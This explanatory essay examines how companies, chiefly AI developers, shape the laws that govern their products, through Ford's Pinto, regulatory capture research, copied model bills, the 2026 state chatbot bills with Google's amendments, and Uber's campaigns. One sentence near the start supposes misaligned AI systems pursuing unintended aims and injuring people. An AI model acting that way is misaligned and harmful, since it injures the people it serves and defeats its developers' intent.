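# How AI developers shape the laws that govern their products, and who bears the risk

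## What it means to fit the law to a product

When a product conflicts with a law, a company can redesign the product or press lawmakers to soften, postpone or replace the law. The second approach is mostly legal, and it is old. Railway companies used it in the nineteenth century and carmakers in the twentieth, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use it now. Much of the argument over AI law concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable and costly general-purpose AI models, though each statute sets its own threshold for who counts as one. Some of it concerns misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developer and users did not intend. If such a system injures someone, the wording of the law determines whether the developer or the user pays, or whether the injured person bears the loss.

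Ford faced this choice with the fuel tank of the Pinto, a small car meant to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. In January 1969, while Ford was designing the car, the US auto safety regulator, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed that every new car should withstand a 20-mile-an-hour rear impact with a barrier without a hazardous fuel leak. The Pinto prototypes failed at 21 miles an hour, when the impact drove the tank forward and punctured it. The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) lists the remedies open to Ford and their price per car, from $1.80 for cross members to $9.95 for a shielded tank above the axle. A package costing $15.30 would have kept the tank safe when a full-size car struck it from behind at 34 to 38 miles an hour. Ford sold the Pinto without these changes and argued against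 the stricter versions of the rule. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), a magazine investigation, reports that Ford lobbied for eight years before altering the 1977 models to comply.

Parts of the Pinto story are exaggerated. The magazine's estimate of 500 to 900 needless deaths was wrong, and *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), which draws on the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, reports 7.0 fatal fire accidents a year per million Pintos against 7.3 for small cars generally. Another analysis found that the Pinto did somewhat worse than its rivals in rear-end fires alone. Ford had also accepted a milder test, in which a moving barrier strikes the car, and chose to meet it by 1973. The court's account is also one-sided, because an appeal court reads the evidence in the light most favourable to whoever won at trial. These corrections do not refute the failed tests, the cheap remedies or the long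 delay.

### From an injury to a payment or an order

Most claims for accidental harm rest on negligence, or liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person must show that the defendant failed to take such care and that this failure caused the injury. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how American courts applied this old and general standard to the first passenger lifts. A builder had to use due diligence, and following the custom of the trade counted in the builder's favour but did not settle the matter. The limit on custom matters in a young industry because its members are still setting their own customs.

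Recklessness means knowingly disregarding a serious risk. It is harder to prove than negligence because the claimant needs evidence of what the company knew, and few claimants find an insider who can provide it. In the Pinto litigation, much of that evidence came from Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash-testing programme. He testified that senior management went ahead knowing of the danger.

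Under strict liability, the defendant is liable whether or not it was careless. For products, the claimant must still prove a defect in how the maker built the item, in its design or in its warnings. Dickinson notes that American courts have let design and warning cases move back towards negligence, so that a claimant who attacks a design must usually show that a reasonable alternative existed. A list of cheap remedies like Ford's is evidence that one did. Courts can also help a claimant who cannot examine how the machine works. Under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), if an accident of that kind ordinarily happens only through carelessness, the defendant has to show that it took care.

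The case itself shows how long all this takes. In May 1972 a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a braking car hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles an hour. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns. Richard Grimshaw, her 13-year-old passenger, survived with severe burns over his whole body. He and Gray's heirs had to sue, obtain evidence of Ford's tests, persuade a jury that the tank was defective and had caused the burns, and then defend the verdict on appeal. Grimshaw argued both negligence and strict liability, while the heirs' case went to the jury on strict liability alone. After a six-month trial, the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, and gave the heirs $559,680. The trial judge told Grimshaw to accept $3.5 million in punitive damages or face a new trial. The appeal court upheld the result nine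 years and a day after the crash.

A lawsuit starts after someone is harmed, while regulation before release, such as the fuel-tank rule, sets conditions that a product must meet before anyone may sell it. Public enforcement relies on officials, who may investigate, fine, prosecute or order a recall. A consumer group asked NHTSA to recall the Pinto in April 1974, and the agency replied that it had too little evidence. It opened an investigation in August 1977, after the magazine article, and told Ford the following May that the fuel system was defective. Ford then recalled about 1.4 million cars, by the agency's estimate, without waiting for a formal hearing. Indiana also prosecuted the company over a fatal Pinto fire, and a jury acquitted it in 1980.

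These routes overlap, and a company that satisfies one may still lose on another. *Polishing up the Pinto* gives the example of the Ford Explorer's Firestone tyres, which NHTSA found defective even though they had passed the federal tests.

A company that wants the law to suit its product can try to change any link in this chain. It can ask legislators to replace negligence with recklessness as the standard for liability, so that it is not liable for carelessness alone. It can also seek a liability shield, a statutory rule that bars or limits claims the ordinary law would allow. A safe harbour is a liability shield for those who meet stated conditions, such as publishing a safety report, and how much it benefits the public depends on how demanding those conditions are. Some statutes require a third-party audit, in which an outside body checks a company's safety practices, while others rely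 on the company's own account of them.

Developers can also try to shape how a law is enforced. A private right of action lets an injured person sue under a statute. Without one, enforcement depends on the budget and willingness of an agency or prosecutor. Federal law can also displace state law, which is called preemption. A federal floor lets states set stricter rules, but a federal ceiling does not, so a weak federal rule can override a strong state one. A company or trade group may also circulate a model bill, which is ready-made statutory text offered to legislators in several places. When changing the law is a significant part of a firm's business plan rather than a sideline, scholars call it regulatory entrepreneurship.

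### Why companies press and legislators listen

The standard explanation comes from two works. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a great deal at stake will organise, while a large group whose members each have little at stake will not. George Stigler applied the economics of self-interest to regulators in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) and concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His examples included weight limits for lorries and occupational licences, which established businesses could use to hold off competitors.

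Ford's own figures show how unequal the stakes in a safety rule can be. In a 1973 memorandum, the company estimated that hardware to limit fuel leaks in rollover crashes would cost $11 a vehicle, or $137 million across the 12.5 million cars and light trucks that all manufacturers sold in a year. It estimated that the hardware would save 180 people from burning to death each year and another 180 from serious injury. The manufacturers knew that the rule would affect them and what it would cost, but the people it would save did not know who they were. An ordinary buyer would pay $11 for a slightly smaller chance of a terrible death, which is too little money to justify hiring a lobbyist.

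Besides money and organisation, companies have the knowledge needed to write a competent rule. In September 1970 Ford's chassis office used the company's crash tests to prepare a reply to the government on the proposed standard, and recorded that the Pinto had the most difficulty complying of any Ford car line. Outsiders could also run crash tests, but they could not easily know what each redesign would cost or how long it would take. Dickinson cites scholarship finding that agencies short of expertise and resources also turn to the industry for guidance on emerging technology.

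With AI, lawmakers depend on developers even in choosing which questions to address. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how industry influences policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and information management in nine. These counts reflect what well-placed people believe, not how much any law changed. Wei and colleagues also accept that industry participation is important to policymaking. Legislators who refused to hear from developers would probably write rules that no one could follow or that missed the danger.

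### When influence becomes capture

Regulatory capture is the steering of rules or regulators toward a regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. People use the term loosely, often for any rule a company likes. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. Whoever alleges capture should first say what the public interest required, specifically enough that evidence could prove them wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from that and toward the industry's interest. Finally, they should show that the industry intended this shift and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

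A law's benefit to an industry proves little about the law's purpose. Stigler thought an observer could infer that purpose from who gained, but the economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation shifts income to someone, so a search for winners always succeeds. A company may gain from a good law by accident, or because the law serves everyone. Carmakers might welcome a single national crash test because it spares them from building different cars for different states, and the test might also save lives.

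The standard is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss concede that it may lead them to miss real cases. Their closest American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct agency that controlled entry to the airline business, and even there they find industry intent and effect hard to prove. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Weak capture makes a regulation less valuable but still better for the public than none, while strong capture leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, or in need of a wholly new one. Stigler's followers looked mainly for rules that shut out competitors, and Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken rules that cost them money.

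The fuel-tank rule looks like a case of corrosion, and it shows how demanding the test for corrosion is. The delay is easy to establish. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (1973), a research body that car insurers fund, reported that the rule was first announced in October 1967, had a proposed start date of January 1970, and under later plans would not take effect until at least September 1976. Ford's intent is also clear, because it filed its objections openly. It is less certain that Ford caused the delay, because other carmakers objected too and the agency itself changed the proposed crash test in August 1970, from a moving barrier to a harsher fixed one.

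It is harder still to say what the public interest required. Ford wrote the 1973 memorandum for the regulator, about rollovers in every manufacturer's vehicles, although *Mother Jones* presented it as proof that Ford had weighed burned customers against its own profits. The memorandum compared the hardware's $137 million cost with a loss to society of $49.5 million, valuing a life at $200,000, a figure NHTSA had calculated the year before. If a life were valued at about $690,000 and the other figures stayed the same, the hardware would pay for itself. Any claim that the industry defeated the public interest here therefore depends on the value of a life, which the memorandum took as given. On the harm done by the delay, *Polishing up the Pinto* reports that a 1983 federal evaluation credited the eventual standard with cutting the fatality rate by 27 per cent, though from a small base.

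In ProMarket, an online economics publication, Carpenter suggested defining the public interest by the laws that Congress has passed, so that capture shows up as a departure from a statute's purpose. This works well enough for judging an agency that neglects its duties, but not for judging a statute that companies helped to write, because the statute may itself be a product of capture. Carpenter and Moss count winning favourable terms in a statute as a principal route to capture, and one that later administrators find very hard to reverse. Anyone judging an AI law that developers helped to shape therefore needs evidence from outside its text about how many people suffered harm, who paid for it, and what the alternative would have cost.

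Three views of AI law lead to different predictions about that evidence. The first is that existing law fits AI poorly, because nobody may be able to trace a harm through an opaque system to a particular person's fault, so legislatures should write tailored rules. The second, which Dickinson defends, is that the general law of negligence, defective products and fraud is already enough. The third, which Dickinson also holds, is that the largest technology companies will capture whatever tailored rules legislatures write.

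## How company-drafted text enters statutes

Only legislators can introduce bills in an American legislature, so a company that wants its wording in a statute has to find a sponsor. The company, or a trade group or law firm working for it, drafts the text and takes it to a member likely to support it. The member's staff or the legislature's drafting office puts the text into standard bill form, and the member looks for co-sponsors. A committee then hears witnesses, sometimes including the people behind the draft, and amends the bill before the full chamber votes. If the bill becomes law, its backers can offer it to other states as already tried.

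Joe Haveman, a Republican state senator in Michigan, worked with a lobbyist from a Lansing law firm on a bill to protect Crown Cork & Seal, an out-of-state packaging manufacturer, from asbestos claims that stemmed from a 1960s merger. Haveman saw a draft, thought it fair and sponsored it, though he said it "had nothing to do with my passion for anything". The company's side needed the same law in all 50 states. He gave this account to *USA TODAY*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, for their 2019 investigation of copied legislation.

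Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, 2006) offers an explanation that was missing from earlier theories, which described lobbying as trading donations for votes or persuading the undecided. Legislators care about more subjects than their offices have time for. A lobbyist who supplies research, a draft and a count of likely votes reduces the work needed to make progress on one subject, so the legislator gets more done on it without changing any opinion. Suppose a senator's office can divide 40 hours a month between housing and children's online safety. Ten hours of free work on the child safety bill is equivalent to ten more hours of staff time that the senator can use only on that bill. The same help would be wasted on an opponent, who doesn't want the bill to advance.

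If Hall and Deardorff are right, legislation can favour groups that can afford to lend staff, even if nobody corrupts a legislator. Their theory is better at explaining which bills advance than how those bills are worded. A sponsor may share a lobbyist's stated aim of protecting children but have no opinion on the definition of "account holder", which may matter most to the company.

The Asbestos Transparency Act, a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), shows the later stages. ALEC is an industry-supported group that writes model bills for conservative state legislators. The act requires people with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, to claim from compensation trusts before they sue a company. That can take months or even a year. Many patients die within a year of diagnosis, and their families can then sue only for far less. When Jerry Sonnenberg introduced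 the bill in the Colorado Senate in 2017, he relied on "my experts" to explain it at the hearing. One was Mark Behrens, a lawyer who co-chaired ALEC's civil justice task force and was a paid consultant to the US Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute. Behrens said the bill only moved the trust claim earlier. Sonnenberg told reporters he had not known about the Chamber connection. Colorado rejected the bill twice, but legislators introduced it in at least 32 states, and 12 enacted it.

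Reuters reported in *Amazon wages secret war on Americans' privacy, documents show* (2021) that Amazon had drafted the bill behind Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act, after raising its political donations in the state tenfold over four years. The act leaves enforcement to the state attorney general and gives consumers no right to sue under it.

### How much text legislators copy

The 2019 investigation produced the largest count of such bills. A dozen statehouse reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills from news coverage, interviews and interest groups' websites. A computer program then compared them with nearly a million bills, most introduced between 2010 and October 2018. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the program first looked for a shared keyword, such as "guns", and then for a shared run of six words, after reducing each word to its root. It scored each pair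 of texts from 0 to 100 by the length and number of the shared passages. The reporters counted only bills that scored 80 or more.

At least 10,000 bills met that threshold, and more than 2,100 of them became law. The reporters classed over 4,000 of the copied bills as benefiting industry, and more than 80 of those limited the public's ability to sue companies. One Wisconsin law restricted compensation for injured nursing-home residents to lost wages, which elderly residents do not have. The reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors. Half knew that they had sponsored a model bill, while 20 did not know the source or claimed to have written at least part of it. Thomas Murt of Pennsylvania had signed on to 72 copied bills, mostly based on short memos that did not mention who had written the bills.

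The count of 10,000 almost certainly understates the copying, because many groups keep their model bills private and the program cannot detect borrowed ideas that legislators have rewritten. The reporters estimated that another 10,000 bills below the threshold also contained copied text. A later tool from the Center for Public Integrity compared bills with one another, without needing a list of model bills, and found at least 47,000 that overlapped substantially with bills in other states.

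The count is harder to interpret as a measure of influence. About a fifth of the copied bills passed, but we can't tell whether copying helped without knowing how often similar uncopied bills pass. Copying also isn't necessarily bad for the public. Some model bills made it easier for members of the military to vote or raised the penalties for human trafficking, and gun-control groups circulate model bills just as manufacturers do. We also can't learn from matching text how many injured people went without compensation because of a copied law. That would require comparing claims and payments before and after the law took effect, preferably with those in states that did not adopt it.

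### Interviews, headlines and public comments

Research on AI policy has mostly used other methods, such as interviews. In 2024, Wei and colleagues published interviews with 17 experts, who feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. These interviews now mainly show what well-placed people expected before the state laws of 2026.

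*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses the literature and news reports to study corporate capture. It lists 27 mechanisms and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common mechanisms were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.

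The list helps a reader recognise a tactic, but the counts depend on what journalists cover. Reporters quote speeches about innovation at summits, but they may not write about a state committee's amendment to a definition. A tactic that appears 40 times in the press may therefore have had less effect on the law than an unreported one that decided who could sue.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested the claim that companies gain control of regulators by supplying more technical information than anyone else can. They collected comments on 40 federal dockets (files of proposed rules or requests for information) from 10 agencies. Removing very short submissions, mass campaigns and attachments left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked its accuracy on documents they had labelled by hand.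 They then compared types of commenter, holding comment length constant.

In public comments, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations gave 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did, and only individuals gave fewer than businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

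This is good evidence against a crude account of regulatory capture in which companies overwhelm agencies with citations, but it is weaker evidence about influence. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, and a company may let its association make the legal case. Citation counts also miss evidence from a company's own tests, like the crash results that Ford used in its reply to the regulator. Earlier studies that Tran and colleagues review found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Comments are also the most public way to approach an agency, while much of the work on a state bill takes place in a sponsor's office.

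### Three clauses in the chatbot bills

*Six states, one playbook*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, compares 2026 bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with a law that Oregon had just passed. All seven require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, refer users who talk about suicide to a crisis service, and follow extra rules for children. The six bills differ from Oregon's law in a few words that narrow who must comply and who may enforce the rules.

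The six bills resemble Oregon's, but their dates suggest that they may not all derive from it. Senator Eliot Bostar introduced the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026) on 21 January, while BillSponsor's *Oregon Senate Bill 1546* (2026), a tracking page, dates the first action on the Oregon bill to 2 February. California had already passed a chatbot law in 2025, and the drafters may all have drawn on that or on another common source. Oregon's law is still a useful benchmark, though a fairly lenient one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) rates it as narrower in scope than the California and Washington laws.

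The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers chatbots designed to simulate a sustained relationship, such as one that poses as a 15-year-old's boyfriend and talks with her every night. The chatbot must do this by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal conversation. The bill exempts customer service software, video-game characters that talk only about the game, and stand-alone voice assistants. A companion chatbot is not exempt merely because it is part of a larger app.

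The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), as introduced, has a wider definition that covers any publicly available AI system that "primarily simulates human conversation", whether or not it simulates a relationship. But the bill exempts a feature within another application that is not itself a conversational AI service. It protects the girl if her chatbot is an app of its own, but if the chatbot is a tab inside a social network, the operator can argue that the bill does not apply. Transformer pointed out that such a clause could exempt Meta and Google, which put chatbots into their existing products.

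Google defended the exemption on the grounds that Google Maps uses generative AI to suggest places to visit and that Gemini, its chatbot, summarises documents in Google Docs. It makes little sense to remind someone every few hours that a document summary is not a person, but this does not justify exempting companion chatbots. Colorado's legislators had language available that drew this distinction. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) would have exempted an embedded feature only if it was not part of a social media platform and its design did not simulate emotional companionship or encourage dependence.

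The next clause concerns what the company knows about the girl's age. In Oregon, the rules for children apply when the operator "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is a minor. Colorado's bill requires that the operator "knows or has reasonable certainty", and Hawaii's requires "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty". If the company's software estimated an 80 per cent chance that she was under 18, the company would surely have reason to believe she was a minor, but it could deny having reasonable certainty. Arizona's bill applied its rules for children only to "an account holder who is a minor", so they would not cover a child who used the service without registering. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, called provisions of this kind a "technical loophole".

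The industry objects on privacy grounds. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that a company cannot confirm that someone is under age without being "privacy invasive". The group thinks even Hawaii's wording could push companies to check ages or gather more data on behaviour. The concern is legitimate, since a company that fears a penalty may ask everyone for identity documents, but it is a weaker argument for ignoring what the company already knows. Oregon's test does not expressly require new data, and an operator unsure of a user's age could apply the children's rules.

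In Oregon, an injured user can sue the operator for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court can order the operator to stop and to pay the user's legal fees. If the operator broke three requirements and the girl was injured as a result, her family could seek at least $3,000 without putting a dollar value on her distress. But *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, by the law firm Miller Nash, notes that the attorney general cannot enforce the statute, so a violation goes unpunished unless someone is injured and sues.

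Colorado's bill as introduced allowed a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation, but only the attorney general could seek it. Nebraska's also relied on the attorney general and ruled out private suits. The girl's family would have to persuade an official to act, and any penalty would go to the state. Jaisimha objects that many attorneys general lack the staff for this work and frequently have to ask for money. Hawaii's consumer protection office similarly asked legislators to fund a technologist who could help its lawyers draft subpoenas and evaluate technical evidence, but the final Hawaii text contains no such funding. In Colorado, the Legislative Council Staff's final fiscal note, *HB 26-1263* (2026), projects a "minimal" increase in the state's workload, which gives no sign that the state expects frequent enforcement.

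Despite these clauses, the family could sue for negligence or a defective product, because Hawaii's statute preserves duties and remedies under other law. They would have to take the longer route that Richard Grimshaw took against Ford, with no minimum award.

Another clause, which received less press attention, appears in both the Colorado and Hawaii texts. It exempts an AI model's developer from liability under the new rules when another firm builds a chatbot on the model. Aidgentic, a small firm that builds AI tools for local businesses, opposed the Hawaii bill because it would hold such builders responsible for flaws in models they do not control. It named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies that could fix those flaws. Aidgentic had an obvious interest in saying so, and a builder does choose its chatbot's persona, but the clause leaves the statutory duty with the company that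 may be less able to change how the model behaves.

### Google's part

The best evidence of a company's influence on these bills comes from Hawaii. Senators there introduced a bill (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026) that covered people who used a chatbot as guests and chatbots integrated into other platforms. At a hearing on 10 February, Google testified in support of the bill and attached eight sets of amendments, with page and line numbers. These requests give some reason to doubt that Google supplied the original draft. The amendments appear in the same bundle as the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026).

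Google asked legislators to require reminders every three hours instead of every hour, remove guest users and integrated systems from the definitions, and grant a one-year delay. It also asked them to delete a duty to prevent suicidal or self-harm content, calling the duty duplicative and not technically feasible, and to strike a provision that, in its view, amounted to a private right of action.

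*Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026) lists the committees' changes, which follow many of these requests. The committees adopted the three-hour interval, deleted the self-harm provision "as duplicative", revised both definitions and delayed the bill's operation until July 2027. They did not follow Google on everything. They agreed to the consumer protection office's request to treat a breach as an unfair or deceptive practice. In one of the largest cuts, they removed a ban on statements simulating emotional dependence or romance after the attorney general's department warned that it might violate the constitutional protection of speech. Google had praised the bill for restricting romantic personas.

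The amendment matches Google's request, so the company's testimony probably mattered, but the match does not prove that it did. The committees gave parity with other states as their reason, and Google had told them that California and New York already used three hours.

Later changes to the bill undid part of Google's success. In April, a conference committee of the Hawaii State Legislature (2026), which reconciles the two chambers' versions, replaced "conversational artificial intelligence service" with "AI companion", defined much as in Oregon's law. *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026), the final text, restored the hourly reminder and took effect on approval. It also dropped the exemption in *SB3001 HD1* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026) for a feature within another application. Google kept what it had asked for on guest users, because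 a "user" must have an account. It also kept the bar on private suits. Under the statute, a breach is an unfair or deceptive practice, but this creates no private right of action and supports none under any other law.

The record in Nebraska is thinner. Bostar told the committee that an amendment came from work with "industry and other stakeholders". A colleague looking at a letter from the trade group TechNet asked, "did they bring you the bill?" Bostar answered that the bill began with his own interest in protecting children and that he then worked with industry on the wording. The transcript of the Nebraska Legislature's *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee* (2026) shows a Google lobbyist thanking him for their conversations since he introduced the bill. Tech Nebraska, a state technology association, praised the bill for not allowing private lawsuits and for protecting model developers.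 Nobody testified against it. A rule requiring sponsors to disclose who drafted their text would have settled the question about TechNet.

This is roughly what Hall and Deardorff would expect. Bostar wanted a child safety law, and the companies helped write it. The text also fitted Google's existing safeguards. Google told both legislatures that it already referred suicidal users to crisis services, and told Hawaii's that Gemini already had safeguards for minors against claims of sentience and simulated human relationships. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* asks for similar federal rules, including a ban on gamified rewards. A company that already meets a standard loses little when it becomes law, while its competitors may have to change their products. The standard may still benefit children if those competitors had been careless.

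No published document shows that Google wrote a model bill for all six states. Its testimony in Nebraska on 9 February and its testimony in Hawaii the next day share whole sentences, so the company used a common script for hearings. Bagchi said that he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill*, a newsletter from the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, describes the Colorado bill as "written by Google lobbyists" but offers no supporting document.

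Text matching would not show who wrote the language either. Colorado's bill and the definition that Google proposed in Hawaii both refer to a service that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction through textual, visual, or aural communications". The 2019 program would have flagged those 12 words, but Google could have written them or copied them from a legislator, or both texts could have drawn on another source.

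The industry was divided over the Hawaii bill. In the House, Google and the Transparency Coalition supported it, while the Entertainment Software Association and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1829-26* (2026). The CCIA repeated its opposition in a 1 April letter to the House judiciary committee (CCIA, 2026).

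### What became of the six bills

Nebraska's bill advanced from committee by eight votes to none (Nebraska Legislature, *Committee Statement LB1185*, 2026), although Transformer had expected it to die there. Legislators folded its provisions into a bill on agricultural data. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy lists 49 votes in favour, one for every seat in Nebraska's single chamber (*Adopt the Agricultural Data Privacy Act*, 2026). The date of Hawaii's act comes from Civil Beat (2026), a local news site. The entries for Arizona, Georgia and Idaho show the status Transformer reported in mid-March.

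| Bill | Google's recorded part | Outcome or reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska LB 1185 | Testified in support; spoke with the sponsor | Law on 17 April 2026, as part of LB 525 |
| Colorado HB26-1263 | Campaigners allege drafting, without documents | Governor signed it on 29 May 2026 |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | Testified in support; proposed line edits | Act 248, 14 July 2026 |
| Arizona HB 2311 | Voiced support | Passed the House and a Senate committee by 17 March |
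| Georgia SB 540 | None reported | Passed the Senate on 6 March |
| Idaho SB 1297 | None reported | Amended and awaiting second reading in the Senate on 18 March |

Colorado's law divided people who wanted children to be safer. In its statement *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026), Healthier Colorado, which supported the bill, calls it the strongest law of its kind in the country. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide after using a chatbot, asked the governor to veto it. The Miami Herald reported that she objected to a standard requiring new protections where "technically feasible", because it would give companies too much power to decide what was feasible. She also said that tech companies had "undoubtedly" made the law behind the scenes, but her criticism of the standard does not depend on that claim. If the developer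 holds most of the evidence about what its system can do, an attorney general will struggle to prove that a missing safeguard was feasible.

The data these statutes require will not resolve the disagreement. From 2028, operators in Hawaii must report their protocols for handling talk of suicide and how many times they referred users to crisis services. Referrals could rise because the chatbot got better at noticing distress, because more distressed people were using it, or because it was sending hotline numbers to people who did not need them. To find out whether the law protects children, researchers would need to know what happened to users afterwards and compare similar users under different rules.

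### A model bill from consumer groups

Consumer groups write model bills too. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, wrote the *People-First Chatbot Bill* with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which campaigns on children's media. A text-matching program would treat a state's copy of it the same way as a copy of an ALEC bill.

Its coverage is nearly the opposite of that in the six bills. It aims to cover all chatbots, so moving a chatbot into another app would not take it outside the law. It protects adults as well as children, so companies would not have to work out users' ages to decide whom to protect, and most of the argument about knowledge of age becomes unnecessary. It also limits the use of chat logs for targeted advertising and restricts the personal data that makes a companion chatbot manipulative. The drawback is that a rule for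 every chatbot applies to a shop's returns assistant as well as a companion chatbot, and Tech Nebraska had asked legislators to avoid such broad coverage.

For liability, the model bill treats a chatbot as a product, like a charger that starts a fire. It adds new duties and leaves existing law on negligence, defective products and deceptive practices in place. Illinois HB 5044 is based on the model bill's liability section. Another bill introduced in Illinois, SB 3444, would limit what developers must pay for harm.

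## How companies get legislators to accept their terms

Google could only ask Hawaii's committees for its amendments, and legislators later reversed some of them. A company is in a stronger position when many voters already use its product and would be angry to lose it. Pollman and Barry's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017) describes firms that seek that position. They start in a legal grey area, grow until a ban would be unpopular, call on their users when officials object, and then get the law settled in their favour.

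Regulatory entrepreneurs enter a business knowing that the law may forbid it, whereas Ford lobbied to protect cars it could already sell. The label applies to a line of business, not to a whole company. Barry and Pollman's 2016 draft cites Google, which ran a clearly legal search engine while developing self-driving cars that most states' laws did not yet provide for. Barry and Pollman concede that the distinction is a matter of degree, since every company would like friendlier laws.

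### Uber and Lyft in the cities

Most large American cities limited the number of taxis by requiring each to have a licence, often called a medallion, and many set the fares. Uber and Lyft, whose apps connect passengers with people driving their own cars, did not buy medallions. They argued that they only brokered rides between private individuals, so the taxi rules on insurance and fingerprint checks did not apply to them. Before Uber launched this kind of service in 2012, it had taken the opposite view. According to Michael Kang's *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), it lobbied local governments to prosecute rivals that offered such rides, and its chief executive called every Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor".

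Uber grew from 60 cities to 250 between 2013 and 2014, in many places cutting fares to almost nothing. It told drivers to ignore official warnings, paid their fines, and used software called Greyball to hide its cars from officials who opened the app. The low fares helped Uber politically as well as commercially, because regular passengers were voters who would notice a ban.

In 2015 the mayor of New York, Bill de Blasio, proposed a cap on Uber's growth. Uber offered free rides to people who would protest at City Hall, and added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a predicted wait of 25 minutes and a link to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan. The passengers' anger may have been real, but Uber wanted them to be angry and had supplied the 25-minute estimate itself.

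The rules in Miami-Dade County were harsher. Passengers had to book any hired car other than a taxi an hour ahead, at a minimum fare more than three times the hourly taxi rate. Uber operated there anyway, with more than 10,000 drivers. In January 2016 the chair of the county commission, a former taxi driver, sponsored a bill that Uber said would force it out. The company emailed its customers asking them to write to their commissioners. Within days the chair withdrew the bill, and an ordinance Uber supported won a preliminary vote ten to two. The county legalised the service that spring.

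Barry and Pollman point out that a credible promise not to enforce an old statute is worth as much to a company as a new statute. Ride companies also asked state legislatures to override city rules, which mattered in Austin, Texas, after they lost a vote there in 2016. Three-quarters of Austin's residents commuted by car and few relied on the apps. They voted 56 to 44 per cent against Uber and Lyft, which left the city. Most residents managed without them, and smaller firms that accepted the rules filled the gap. The following year the Texas legislature overrode Austin's rules, and Uber and Lyft returned.

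### Proposition 22

The largest of these fights was over whether drivers were employees. In 2018 California's Supreme Court adopted a test that treats workers as employees unless the company can show, among other things, that they do work outside its usual business. Uber would struggle to show that driving passengers was outside its usual business. The legislature wrote the test into a statute, Assembly Bill 5, in 2019. The state and three cities sued Uber and Lyft in May 2020, and in August a judge ordered the companies to treat their drivers as employees. Both companies threatened to suspend service in California within days, but an appeals court put the order on hold.

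Uber, Lyft and the delivery company DoorDash sponsored Proposition 22, a California ballot measure to classify app drivers as independent contractors. The companies behind it spent more than $200 million, and opponents, mostly unions, spent about $20 million. Roughly 59 per cent of voters approved the measure in November 2020. Legislators can amend it only by a seven-eighths vote in each chamber, and only in keeping with its purpose, which makes it much harder to change than an ordinary statute. The state's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

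The measure guarantees drivers 120 per cent of the minimum wage, but only for "engaged" time, from accepting a request to completing it. If the minimum wage is $15 and a driver is logged in for 30 hours a week, 20 of them engaged, the guarantee is $360 (20 hours at $18). An employee paid the minimum wage for all 30 hours would receive $450. The driver also gets 30 cents per engaged mile towards the cost of the car, which may not cover it. Ken Jacobs and Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2019 that the guaranteed minimum was worth only $5.64 an hour after waiting time and expenses, though many drivers earn more than the minimum.

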